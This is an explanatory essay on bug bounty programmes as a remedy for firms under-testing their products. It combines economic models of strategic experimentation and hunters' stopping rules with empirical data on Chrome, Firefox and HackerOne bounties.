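# Bounties for discovered failures as a remedy for too little learning from bad news

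## What is learning from bad news, and why do firms do too little of it?

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they find in a product and report to the company or project that makes it. Netscape ran one for its web browser in 1995, and most of the largest technology companies run one now. People usually defend bounties by saying that outsiders notice things employees miss, but there is also an economic argument. What a firm learns by testing its own product is useful to its customers and rivals too, but the firm alone pays for the test, so it will tend to test less than would be best for all of them together. Paying outsiders for the failures they discover might make up part of that shortfall, and how much depends on what causes it.

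### Learning while nothing happens

Take an electric kettle with a new kind of heating base. Suppose that a sound design never overheats, while a bad one overheats at random, on average once in two years of use. A household buys the kettle thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the design is bad. Each month of trouble-free boiling is a little evidence that it isn't, because a bad kettle might well have overheated by then. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

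$$p_t=\frac{p_0\,e^{-\lambda t}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{-\lambda t}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting probability that the design is bad, $\lambda$ is the rate at which a bad one fails (0.5 a year), and $t$ is the number of years without a failure. The household's 30 per cent falls to 21 per cent after one year, 14 after two and about 5 after four. Over those four years without a failure, its confidence that the design is sound rises from 70 to 95 per cent. If the base then overheats once, confidence drops to zero, because a sound design never overheats in this example. The drop is smaller if sound kettles also overheat occasionally. If a sound kettle overheated once in twenty years on average, the household would put the chance of a bad design at about 15 per cent after two years without an incident, and a single incident would then raise it to about 64 per cent.

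In bad-news learning, the informative event is a failure, so the product looks safer the longer it goes without one. Researchers hoping for a breakthrough, by contrast, become more pessimistic with each month that passes without one.

An owner learns nothing about a kettle that stays in a cupboard, so somebody has to run the risk of using it. Users can also pool their evidence. Two households that compare notes learn in one year what a single household learns in two, and a third household that only listens learns just as much without using a kettle at all.

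### The Breakdowns model

*Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) sets out the standard model of this situation and opens with the example of aircraft batteries. Boeing put lithium-ion batteries in its 787 because they are lighter than the older nickel–cadmium kind. Airbus planned to use them in its A350, but went back to nickel–cadmium after a series of fires that the batteries were suspected of causing on Boeing's aircraft. Economists call it strategic experimentation when several parties can each run costly trials and all of them learn from any one party's result.

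In the model, each of $N$ firms divides its operations between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option costs a known amount $s$ per unit of time. The risky option costs nothing until it breaks down, and each breakdown costs $h$ on average. Breakdowns arrive at a low rate $\lambda_0$ if the risky option is good and at a high rate $\lambda_1$ if it is bad. Keller and Rady assume that a good risky option costs less than the safe one on average and a bad one costs more. The risky option's quality is the same for every firm, and no firm knows it. Every firm sees which options the others are using and every breakdown, so they all share one belief $p$, the probability that the risky option is bad. While nothing breaks, $p$ drifts down, and it drifts faster when more firms are using the risky option. Each breakdown makes $p$ jump up. The firms do not compete for customers, so they affect one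 another only through the information they produce.

The simplest case is when a good option never fails ($\lambda_0=0$), so one breakdown proves the option is bad and everyone returns to the safe option for good. Firms then only have to decide how much initial doubt to accept. A firm that cared only about today's costs would use the risky option when $p$ is below $s/(\lambda_1 h)$. A firm that looks ahead will accept some expected loss now, because a period without breakdowns can lead to years of low-cost operation, and it can always switch back after a breakdown.

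Suppose the firms act together and all use the risky option until something breaks. If the option is good, they pay nothing, ever. If it is bad, a breakdown comes sooner or later, they split its cost $N$ ways, and each pays $s$ from then on. Comparing the expected cost of this plan with the certain cost $s$ gives the highest $p$ at which the plan is worth following:

$$p^*_N=\frac{(r+N\lambda_1)\,s}{(rh+Ns)\,\lambda_1}$$

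The rate $r$ measures how heavily the firms discount the future. Keller and Rady illustrate the model with $r=1$, $s=2$, $h=8$ and $\lambda_1=1$. With those values, the short-sighted firm stops at $p=0.25$, a far-sighted firm on its own at 0.40, and two firms acting together at 0.50. The pair can tolerate more doubt because each trial informs both firms while they share its cost. When even a good option sometimes fails, there is a similar cutoff, but it has no simple formula. The firms continue after a breakdown only if the jump leaves $p$ below that cutoff.

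When the two firms decide separately, each chooses its best action given the shared belief and the other's action. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, they use the risky option fully only while $p$ is below 0.33. Between 0.33 and about 0.46, each uses it for part of its operations, and that part shrinks as $p$ rises. Above 0.46 neither uses it, although they would jointly gain from using it when $p$ is between 0.46 and 0.50.

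The reason is that the cooperating pair weighs what a firm stands to learn from a trial against half the trial's cost, because the partner bears the other half. A separate firm weighs the same benefit against the whole cost of its own trial, and it knows that it will learn from the other firm's trials whether or not it runs any. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003), an earlier model with good news instead of bad, describes the information as a public good, because once anyone has produced it, everyone has it. Each player is therefore tempted to free-ride, that is, to leave others to pay for information that it will also use.

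The temptation can be strong enough that two firms together produce less information than one would alone. With $p$ just under 0.40, a firm with no one to learn from would use the risky option for all of its operations, while two separate firms would each use it for about 29 per cent of theirs. At higher values of $p$ the two firms produce more information, because the lone firm has given up on the risky option and they still try it a little. Keller and Rady attribute this to encouragement. A trial that brings no bad news makes the other firm more optimistic and so more willing to run its own trials, which partly makes up for the first firm's trouble.

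### When firms cannot see who is trying

That encouragement works only if the other firm can see the trial. Bonatti and Hörner (2016), in *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, kept breakdowns public but made the firms' choices private. In one of their examples, tax evasion, the decision to evade is private but getting caught is typically public. A period without breakdowns could then mean either that the risky option is good or that nobody has been using it.

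If a firm knew that its rival would start soon, it would do best to wait and learn from the rival's experience, but if the rival's start were far off, waiting would waste time and the firm should start today. Over the range of beliefs where this matters, no pair of fixed starting dates satisfies both firms. In the equilibrium that Bonatti and Hörner derive, each firm therefore picks its starting date at random. A firm that starts early becomes confident faster than one that starts late, so firms with the same public record come to hold different beliefs.

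In this version, no firm starts when $p$ is above the cutoff for a lone firm (0.40 in the running example), because a trial that no one sees cannot encourage anyone. Adding more firms slows learning at first and leaves each firm no better off. The comparison below uses the formulas of the two papers with Keller and Rady's example values.

| Who decides | Highest $p$ at which anyone uses the risky option | What happens at $p=0.36$ |
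|---|---|---|
| Two firms acting together | 0.50 | Both use it fully, at once |
| Two separate firms, choices visible | 0.46 | Each uses it for about 63 per cent of its operations |
| One firm with no one to learn from | 0.40 | It uses it fully, at once |
| Two separate firms, choices hidden | 0.40 | Each starts at once with a probability of about 19 per cent, and otherwise waits |

When news is bad, it helps for firms to show one another what they are trying. Bonatti and Hörner point out that the reverse holds for good news, where a visible trial without a breakthrough discourages everyone watching. They mention the US Food and Drug Administration's identification system for medical devices as the sort of arrangement their result favours, since it provides information on how widely people use a device as well as on its outcomes.

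The shortfall may not be inevitable if firms can punish free-riders. Keller and Rady rule out such punishment by letting firms respond only to the current belief. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, allowed it in a family of related models. If all the other players stop experimenting as soon as one of them shirks, the shirker loses their information as well as its own, and in many of these models that threat is enough to restore the efficient amount of experimentation. For breakdowns they only conjecture the same result. The threat also requires each player to see what the others are doing, and a firm can rarely tell from outside how hard a rival is testing. Even players who can see each other may not behave this way. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein, with good news, in which subjects took turns experimenting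 and did not follow the efficient pattern. Firms that cannot watch and punish one another still seem likely to experiment too little.

### Two firms and one component

A simple example illustrates most of the problem. Two firms buy the same component for their products. Testing the component would cost 6 and save each firm 5 by catching a flaw early. The test would therefore save the firms 10 in total, 4 more than it costs. But a firm that pays for the test alone loses 1 while its rival gains 5, so neither pays.

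Splitting the bill would leave each firm 2 better off, but the firms would have to agree to it, and each would still prefer the other to pay the whole bill. The problem gets worse with more firms. With fifty, the test is worth 250 in total, yet no single firm gains by buying it. Widely shared software that nobody funds is in roughly this position. If the test saved each of two firms 7, either would buy it if sure that the other would not. The likely result is then delay, as each waits for the other to go first.

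A firm that will not spend 6 on a test to save 5 will not spend 6 on bounties to save 5 either. A bounty helps if outsiders can do the same search for less than 5, or if somebody collects the money for it from both firms.

### Three causes of the shortfall

In the example, the firm holds back because its rival would learn for free. Firms can also test too little when they have no rivals.

Suppose a single firm could spend 6 on a test that prevents harm of 10, of which 4 would fall on the firm, as refunds and repairs, and 6 on its customers. The firm skips the test because it would spend 6 to save itself 4. Liability and lost business shift some of the customers' harm back onto the firm, but seldom all of it. Keller and Rady's model leaves out this cause because its firms bear the full cost of their own breakdowns. Adding it makes a lone firm use the risky option more. If the firm pays only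 half the cost of each breakdown ($h=4$ instead of 8), the formula above lets it go ahead at any $p$ up to 0.67, rather than 0.40. The firm then learns plenty from bad news, but after release and at its customers' expense. It does too little deliberate searching for failures before release, which is the kind of learning a bounty is meant to buy.

The last cause is publicity. Breakdowns in both models are public immediately, whereas a firm's own test result is private until the firm or somebody else releases it. Suppose a test costs 6 and saves the firm 10, no rivals would learn from the result, and no customers are at risk. If news of the flaw would cost the firm another 5 on average in lost sales and lawsuits, testing would leave it 1 worse off. The firm might instead test, repair its own product and keep quiet. That avoids the publicity and stops rivals from learning for free, but a rival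 that uses the same component goes on shipping the flaw.

These causes call for different remedies. Firms that use the same component can share the cost of testing it. When failures harm customers, the firm should have to answer for more of that harm. The publicity problem is harder, because the firm that does the right thing suffers for it. Bonatti and Hörner make a related point about subsidies, which in their model increase experimentation but leave firms' starting dates and beliefs as scattered as before. They think group insurance may do better, with the other firms partly compensating any firm that has a breakdown. An ordinary bounty is closer to the subsidy, because it pays the person who finds the bad news while the firm concerned still takes the loss.

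### The life of a bounty report

A developer that offers a bounty first publishes its scope, which sets out the products and kinds of flaw that count and what outsiders may do while looking. The developer also publishes a reward table with a price or price range for each level of severity. Hunters, the outsiders who search in the hope of a bounty, then work at their own expense for as long as the likely reward seems to cover the effort. A hunter who finds a flaw sends the developer a private report with enough detail to reproduce it.

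The developer's staff then triage the report, checking whether it is real, new and serious. Someone who reports a flaw second normally gets nothing. If the report passes, the developer pays the hunter and repairs the flaw, in the order its rules set. Disclosure comes last. Under coordinated disclosure, the hunter reports the flaw privately first and publishes it once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Disclosure matters a good deal in the two-firm example because the second firm saves its 5 only if the fix or the news reaches it.

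Most of these parts were already present in 1995. On 10 October of that year Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser, to run from 11 October until the finished browser shipped. Alice de 'nonymous (1995) copied out the rules, with sardonic comments, in *Bugs Bounty??*, a post to the cypherpunks mailing list. Netscape would send a cheque for $1,000 to the first person to find each severe security bug that it could reproduce. Finders of lesser security bugs could choose goods from the company's store, and finders of severe bugs unrelated to security would enter a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. The poster calculated that the mugs would cost Netscape about as much as one of its shares, and objected that the company did not promise to answer every question it received.

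Netscape also kept the right to decide what counted as severe, the Associated Press reported that week in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. A hunter therefore found out only after doing the work whether Netscape thought it was worth anything. The rules reproduced in the post set no deadline for Netscape to fix a reported bug or let anyone publish it.

A Netscape spokesperson told Newsbytes (1995) that, as far as the company could determine, this was the first contest of its kind. Duo's *Lawyers Bugs and Money When Bug Bounties Went Boom* describes a forerunner from 1983, when Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system, VRTX. The company used the possible absence of bad news as a sales pitch, telling readers of its advertisement that if they had not won a car after a year, it was because VRTX had no bugs. A year without a claim is evidence of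 a sound product only to the extent that people looked for bugs, and buyers could not tell from the advertisement how many did. Bonatti and Hörner's firms face the same problem when they cannot tell whether a technology has produced no bad news because it is good or because nobody has used it.

Few companies copied either offer at first. According to Duo, the idea caught on only with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Milestone* (2013) dates its first payments to security researchers to 14 September 2004. Bounties have since become common in information technology but are still unusual in other industries. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* reports that nine of the ten largest information-technology companies in the United States offer one, as do six of the ten largest in China, but more than 80 per cent of the Forbes Global 500 had none by 2021. Many companies that offer bounties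 limit them to selected systems.

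## What does paying for a discovered failure change?

A hunter who has searched a product for a week and found nothing must decide whether to search for another. A small model shows how the reward affects that decision and how much searching a developer gets for its money. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, but its stopping rule comes from *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016), which derived it for innovation prizes where contestants do not know when they start whether the innovation is feasible.

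### How long a hunter keeps looking

Suppose a developer releases a program that has one serious flaw with probability $p_0$ and otherwise has none. If the flaw exists, a hunter finds it at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Each hour costs the hunter $c$ in effort and forgone pay, and a find earns the reward $R$. When the hunter thinks the flaw is there with probability $p$, the next hour brings in $p\lambda R$ on average. Searching pays as long as that exceeds $c$, so the hunter stops when $p$ has fallen to

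$$p^*=\frac{c}{\lambda R}$$

Until then $p$ falls according to the formula for the kettle, with $t$ now counting hours of searching.

The stopping rule is based only on the next hour, but a far-sighted hunter would follow it too, because a bounty pays once and $p$ only falls during an unsuccessful search. If the next hour is not worth its cost, no later hour will be either. In the model of Cripps and colleagues, by contrast, a success opens up a stream of later payoffs, so it is worth continuing for a while after the next trial's own expected payoff has fallen below its cost.

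Suppose there is an even chance that a serious flaw exists, and a hunter would need 100 hours on average to find it, at a cost of $50 an hour. If the bounty is $10,000 or less, nobody starts. If it is $25,000, the hunter gives up after about 139 hours, when the remaining risk (the probability that the flaw is still there when searching stops) has fallen to 20 per cent. If it is $50,000, the hunter searches for up to 220 hours and the remaining risk falls to 10 per cent.

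The starting probability of a flaw affects how long the search lasts but not the probability at which it stops. If everyone already put the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent, a $25,000 reward would prompt no searching. Google (2015) described something similar when it wrote that its bugs had become harder to find, which was good news but could discourage researchers who spent time looking and found little.

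Suppose the flaw would do $10 million of harm if nobody found it, and that repairing it is free. By the same rule, with the harm in place of the reward, searching is worthwhile until the remaining risk falls to 0.05 per cent, after about 760 hours. The search would cost only about $21,500 on average, because it ends early if the flaw turns up, and it would prevent nearly all of an expected loss of $5 million. Halac and colleagues show that a prize produces the efficient amount of effort only if it equals the full value of success, which here is $10 million.

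### Why the reward is smaller than the harm

No developer would offer that much, partly because it seldom bears the whole harm. If customers would bear $9 million of the damage, discovering the failure saves the developer only $1 million, so it would lose money on any larger reward.

A developer that bore all $10 million would still offer a reward far below that, because a higher reward also has to be paid for finds that a lower one would have bought. Raising the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 lifts the chance of a find from 37.5 to 44.4 per cent. The additional searching costs the hunter about $2,400 on average, but the developer's expected bill rises by about $12,800, most of it extra money for finds it would have had anyway. Each additional flaw therefore costs the developer roughly $185,000, although the posted reward is $50,000.

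If $D$ is what the flaw would cost the developer, its best reward is the one that maximises $D-R$ times the chance of a find. The sponsor in Halac and colleagues' model faces the same choice, and never offers the full value because that would leave it with no gain. For a single hunter who follows the stopping rule, the best reward works out as

$$R=\frac{c}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\cdot\frac{c}{\lambda}\left(D-\frac{c}{\lambda}\right)}$$

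Because of the square root, a tenfold increase in the developer's loss raises its best offer only about threefold.

| Reward | Longest search | Chance of finding a flaw | Remaining risk after an unsuccessful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 139 hours | 37.5% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 220 hours | 44.4% | 10% |
| $75,500 (best offer of a developer that would lose $1 million) | 265 hours | 46.5% | 6.6% |
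| $229,000 (best offer of a developer that would lose $10 million) | 380 hours | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| $10 million (the full harm) | 760 hours | just under 50% | 0.05% |

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a richer model. In that model, the best bounty for a minor flaw is half the developer's own expected loss.

A reward well below the harm can still bring enough searching, though. The lone hunter makes a good profit on the early hours, when a find is still likely, and the developer keeps the reward down partly to limit that profit. Competition among hunters can limit it instead. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) studies a crowd whose members each decide once whether to pay for a chance of finding something. Only one of those who find it wins the prize. People join as long as they expect to gain, even if some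 of their gain comes at the expense of others already searching. In a very large crowd, people keep joining until the prize only just covers the searchers' costs.

Suppose many hunters could each spend 100 hours, at a cost of $5,000, for a 63 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. For a developer that would lose $10 million from an undiscovered flaw, the large-crowd formula in *Crowdsearch*, adjusted for the even chance that there is no flaw, gives a best reward of about $102,000, or about 1 per cent of the harm. About ten hunters would then search, and if none of them found anything, the remaining risk would be 0.16 per cent. Another 100-hour block of searching would not be worth its cost.

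This result needs a large supply of hunters who can all search at the same low cost. In another example from Gersbach and colleagues, searching costs each person at least a quarter of the prize and has a one-in-two chance of success. Inviting ten people gives a 48 per cent chance that somebody finds the object, and inviting a thousand gives 79 per cent. Inviting more people never raises the chance above 80 per cent, because each extra searcher makes the others less likely to win and so less willing to take part. However well hunters compete, they also respond to the reward that the developer posts, which still reflects only the developer's own share of the harm.

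### From bad news to good news

Within those limits, a bounty gives someone a reason to want to find a failure. In Keller and Rady's model, firms become more willing to use a risky technology the longer it goes without a breakdown, because they infer that it is probably sound. Bounty hunters who go a while without finding a failure also infer that the product is probably sound, but this makes them less willing to keep searching.

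A bounty paid only for the first report also discourages searchers from waiting for one another. Firms that will share the result of a trial each prefer somebody else to run it. Bounty hunters gain nothing from another hunter's find, and one who waits may lose the reward. In Halac and colleagues' model, when the whole prize goes to the first success and that success is announced at once, every contestant works at full effort until their shared belief that success is possible falls too low to justify continuing. Adding contestants gets them to that point sooner but doesn't change the belief at which they stop. Two hunters competing for $50,000 would each put in up to 110 hours, where one would have put in 220. If the contest instead splits the prize among everyone who succeeds and still announces each success, contestants may again be tempted to wait.

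Real bounties usually keep a report quiet until a fix is ready, so a hunter may be looking for a flaw that someone else has already reported. Halac and colleagues find that such secrecy discourages effort in a winner-takes-all contest. In the example with two hunters, each would stop after about 99 hours instead of 110, and the remaining risk would be 12 per cent instead of 10. A developer could avoid this by announcing, without details, that it has received a valid report, but attackers would then also learn that there is a flaw to find.

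When only the first report is paid, hiding hunters' failures from one another does not keep them searching longer. A hunter can win only if all the others have failed, so it makes sense to act as though they had. Halac and colleagues show that hiding results can increase effort if the successful contestants share the prize equally, because another person's success then proves that the task is possible without taking away the whole reward. Few developers would want to pay several people for the same flaw, but the result suggests that paying nothing for duplicates can reduce effort.

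### Learning without the accident

In the Breakdowns model, a firm learns only by using the risky option, and the bad news it learns from is the damage itself. A bounty can let a developer learn of a flaw before it does any damage, because a hunter can attack a copy of the program on a private machine or a test account with nothing in it. The equivalent for kettles would be to pay a laboratory to boil them until one overheated.

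This matters most where a failure would harm customers, because a bounty lets the firm learn about the failure before an accident and for less money. In the running example, learning from an accident costs $10 million, while even the longest search in the table costs about $21,500 on average. The firm also no longer has to wait for enough customers to use the product for long enough to reveal the failure.

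The separation lasts only if the hunter finds the flaw first. Gal-Or and colleagues include criminal hackers who look for the same severe flaws, and a flaw that a criminal finds first still causes damage. If one hunter and one criminal search equally effectively, the criminal is first in half of the cases where someone finds the flaw. With ten such hunters, the criminal would be first in one case in eleven. In the simple model, one person searching for 220 hours does as well as ten people searching for 22 hours each, but when an attacker is also searching, the ten do much better.

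### What stays the same

A bounty does little to solve the problem of rivals who learn for free. Suppose ten firms use the same component, and a flaw in it would cost each of them $1 million. A firm acting alone would offer $75,500, and an unsuccessful search would leave a remaining risk of 6.6 per cent. Acting together, the firms would offer $229,000 and reduce that remaining risk to 2.2 per cent. But each firm has as much reason as before to let the others pay, and the hunter earns the same whether the paying firm publishes the flaw or keeps it from the other nine.

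A bounty also produces little evidence that a product is safe. A hunter who finds nothing earns nothing, so has no reason to report the search. The developer receives no report whether a skilled person searched for 139 hours or nobody looked. If it considers those two possibilities equally likely, receiving no report lowers its estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50 per cent to about 38 per cent. A reliable record of the 139-hour search would lower the estimate to 20 per cent.

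Some developers pay for unsuccessful searches. In January 2015, Google announced Vulnerability Research Grants, which it pays before a researcher has submitted any bug. Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* offer between $500 and $3,133.70, and a researcher who finds nothing keeps the money and has the same chance of another grant. A researcher who finds a vulnerability can also claim the normal reward. Google says in the rules that it offers grants instead of simply raising its rewards because it also benefits from knowing about products in which bugs were hard to find.

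At $50 an hour, the largest grant covers about 63 hours. In the running example, searching that long without finding a flaw would lower the probability that one exists from 50 to 35 per cent, which is useful but far from conclusive. Google also has to trust that the work took place. It offers the grants mainly to people who have already reported good bugs, and they can choose whether to complete the survey describing what they examined.

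Another way to measure searching is to plant flaws on purpose. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, point out that organisations often cannot tell how many people are taking part in their programmes, and suggest that planted bugs could show how many there are and how far they have got. If hunters reported nine of ten planted flaws and no real ones, an even chance that a real flaw of the same difficulty exists would fall to about 9 per cent, because they would probably have found it. If they reported none of the ten, the lack of real reports would be little evidence that no real flaw exists. The difficulty is planting flaws that are as hard to find as the real ones.

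Planted bugs can also get people to search, which is the main reason Gersbach and colleagues recommend them. A planted bug certainly exists, so a prize for it attracts hunters who doubt there is a real bug, and they may find a real one while searching. In one example with a small budget, moving part of the money to a planted bug raises the organisation's net gain by about a quarter.

### Which assumptions matter most

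Even a complete log of hours is only as informative as the estimate of how long the flaw takes to find. If the average is 200 hours instead of 100, then 139 unsuccessful hours leave a risk of 33 per cent, not 20. If it is 1,000 hours, the risk is still 47 per cent, and the developer has learned almost nothing. A $50,000 reward would not attract hunters to a flaw that hard to find, because for that amount they start only if the average is below 500 hours.

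Researchers who test software automatically have the same problem, although their machines keep perfect records. A common method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any makes it crash. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, and concludes that it is unclear what to believe about the remaining flaws. The method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both, does not carry over to fuzzing. It is hard to tell when two crashes have the same cause, and fuzzing samples are not independent.

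*STADS* (2018) is more optimistic. It treats each new path through a program as a newly discovered species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal another. That chance is an upper limit on the probability that the next input exposes a new vulnerability. If a million inputs have been tried since the last new path, a simple estimate is one in a million. The two positions are compatible because the estimate applies to the next input from the same machine. It is a poor guide to what a person with a different idea might try, and with a bounty nobody even knows how many inputs have been tried.

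It is also unrealistic to assume that a hunter is as likely to succeed in the two-hundredth hour as in the first. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined roughly in proportion to $1/t^{0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since the launch. Part of the decline comes from hunters moving to newer programmes. But each hunter also found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each person has a particular set of skills and soon exhausts what those skills can find. If they are right, one person working 220 hours would find fewer bugs than ten people working 22 hours each. Their data do not include how long hunters worked, so they could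 not test the stopping rule itself.

A hunter's stopping point depends only on the ratio between the reward and the cost of an hour, so a tool that cut the cost from $50 to $5 would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in the reward. A bounty of $25,000 would then keep the search going for up to 389 hours and leave a remaining risk of 2 per cent. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) write in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* that large language models have made vulnerabilities cheaper to find but have also increased the number of poor reports. They therefore add two costs to Gal-Or and colleagues' model, one for checking reports and one that hunters pay to take part. The simple model sets both to zero, which makes bounties look cheaper than they are.

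Under the most generous assumption, the developer fixes every reported flaw immediately and at no cost. With a $25,000 reward, there is then a 12.5 per cent chance that a flaw exists and the hunter misses it, for an expected harm of $1.25 million. Raising the reward to $229,000 cuts the expected harm to about $112,000. If the developer fixed only half of the reported flaws, the same increase would reduce the expected harm only from about $3.1 million to $2.6 million.

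## Do bounties find failures that would otherwise stay hidden, and does paying more find more?

A bounty adds to what a developer learns only if hunters report flaws that the developer's own staff would have missed or found too late. Nobody can observe what the staff would have found without the bounty, so researchers have compared the flaws that insiders and outsiders report in the same product, and counted how often two people find the same flaw independently. Web browsers suit both methods because the developers of Chrome and Firefox keep long public records of security reports.

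### Insiders and outsiders

In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code, and 6,066 on Firefox. The Chromium reports run from 2008 to 2022 and the Firefox ones from 2012 to 2022. The researchers used email addresses, labels and comments to tell insiders from outsiders, and found that outsiders had sent 48 per cent of the Chromium reports and 30 per cent of the Firefox reports.

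Insiders and outsiders tended to report different flaws. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory reserved for it, while outsiders most often reported code that keeps using memory the program has already given up. In Firefox, both groups most often reported code that reads or writes outside its memory, but insiders most often reported flaws in the JavaScript compiler, and outsiders in the code that handles the structure of web pages. In both browsers, outsiders reported more of the critical flaws than insiders did.

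Atefi and colleagues conclude that bounties complement the skills of internal teams. The differences between what insiders and outsiders found are too large to be chance, but they do not prove that insiders would have missed what outsiders found. An insider who spent this month on the JavaScript compiler might have reached the page-handling code next month.

Comparing the versions in which people found the flaws is more informative. About 79 per cent of outsiders' Chromium reports concerned stable releases, which ordinary people use, compared with 50 per cent of insiders' reports. For Firefox the figures were 58 and 46 per cent. A flaw in a stable release has already got past the developer's own tests, and it leaves users exposed until somebody fixes it.

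Insiders would have caught some of the other flaws within days. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020) introduced a four-day grace period after each code change. If an insider finds a new flaw during those four days, an outsider who reports the same flaw gets nothing. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) shifted the rewards further towards original research and away from findings that internal processes already catch.

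### The comparison with hired staff

Some outsiders would report flaws without pay, so not every outside report results from a bounty. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* that, over about three years, the bounty programmes themselves accounted for 28 per cent of the repaired vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24 per cent of those in Firefox's. Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each. Firefox's cost about $570,000 for 190 bounties, or $3,000 each.

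Finifter and colleagues judged that both browsers' programmes compared well with the cost of full-time security researchers. SecurityWeek reported their estimate that bounties could be from two to hundreds of times as cost-effective. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, later put the cost of the two programmes at about $177,000 and $240,000 a year, roughly the cost of three or four software engineers in London. In their own data, collected around the start of 2019, the average HackerOne programme paid about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports.

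These prices are old and leave out some costs. Sridhar and Ng (2021) note in *Hacking for good* that the HackerOne figure excludes platform fees, the cost of managing a programme and checking reports, and the time of hunters who found nothing. Finifter and colleagues found that most people who received a reward had received only one, and that hunting did not typically pay as well as a full-time job. A developer may therefore get more searching than it pays for. That makes a bounty attractive to a firm that would otherwise test too little, but it doesn't mean the searching is cheap once hunters' unpaid time is counted.

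### When two people find the same flaw

Finding a flaw is also more useful if attackers would otherwise have found it. If they never would have, repairing it prevents no harm, and the repair may reveal the flaw to people who can use it against machines that haven't been updated. Some earlier researchers argued on these grounds that looking for flaws did little good, but their argument works only if different people very rarely find the same flaw independently.

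In Atefi and colleagues' data, more than one person reported 8.6 per cent of the flaws in Chromium's stable releases and 9.3 per cent of those in Firefox's. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated that 12.7 per cent of flaws across several products were found more than once, with rates of 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. They issued these revised figures after Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in an earlier version. A RAND study with less data had put the rate at around 6 per cent within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*.

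All these figures probably understate how often somebody else would have found a flaw. Once the developer repairs it, nobody can find it again, and a hunter who suspects that a flaw is already known has little reason to send a report that will earn nothing. Attackers don't send reports at all. On the other hand, hunters who use the same tools and pursue the same rewards may find the same flaws as each other more often than they find the same flaws as attackers. A rediscovery rate of one in ten makes it hard to believe that the chance of an attack is negligible, but it isn't an estimate of that chance.

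Rediscoveries also cluster in time. For Chrome and Android, Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent came within a month of the original disclosure. Atefi and colleagues found that the rate fell steeply over the first few days and then stayed low for a long period. They infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may remain hidden for years. The kettle example assumed that a bad design fails at a constant rate, but if the easy flaws turn up early, a long quiet period afterwards is weaker evidence that no hard ones remain.

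Developers seem to catch many of the easy flaws before release. In Chromium, flaws in development versions were about twenty times as likely to be rediscovered as flaws in stable releases, if one divides each rediscovery rate by the number of hunters and the number of days they had. The unadjusted rate for development versions was 4.3 per cent, about half the rate for stable releases, but only 198 outsiders reported flaws in development versions, compared with 1,297 for stable ones, and the developers repaired those flaws in an average of 12 days instead of 81. The same rough adjustment for Firefox gives a ratio of only 1.4.

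Atefi and colleagues also identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases, and about 71 per cent were of high severity, compared with 45 per cent of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5 per cent of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 26 per cent of outsiders' reports. Outsiders reported few flaws in XPConnect, the Firefox component that attackers exploited most.

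Atefi and colleagues suggest that developers should use rewards to steer hunters towards the flaws attackers want. That seems sensible, but comparing the flaws hunters report with those attackers exploit is a little unfair to hunters. If a hunter reports a flaw in time for the developer to repair it, attackers may never exploit it, in which case it won't appear among the exploited flaws. If a bounty programme worked perfectly against one type of flaw, attackers would exploit only the other types.

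### Why the number of hunters matters

Maillart and colleagues, whose data on 35 HackerOne programmes suggested that each hunter soon runs out of finds in any one programme, also estimated what this does to a hunter's income. If $P_k$ is the frequency with which hunters reach their $k$th find in one programme, and $R_k$ is the total reward up to that point, the expected payoff follows

$$U_k=P_kR_k\propto k^{-1.85}\times k^{1.40}=k^{-0.45}$$

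Within a single programme, later finds pay more, but not by enough to make up for their rarity. The expected payoff follows a power law in the number of finds, with exponent $-0.45$, so at the tenth find it is about 35 per cent of what it was at the first. Hunters do better by moving between programmes, where the exponent is $+0.19$ and the expected payoff at the tenth find is about one and a half times that at the first.

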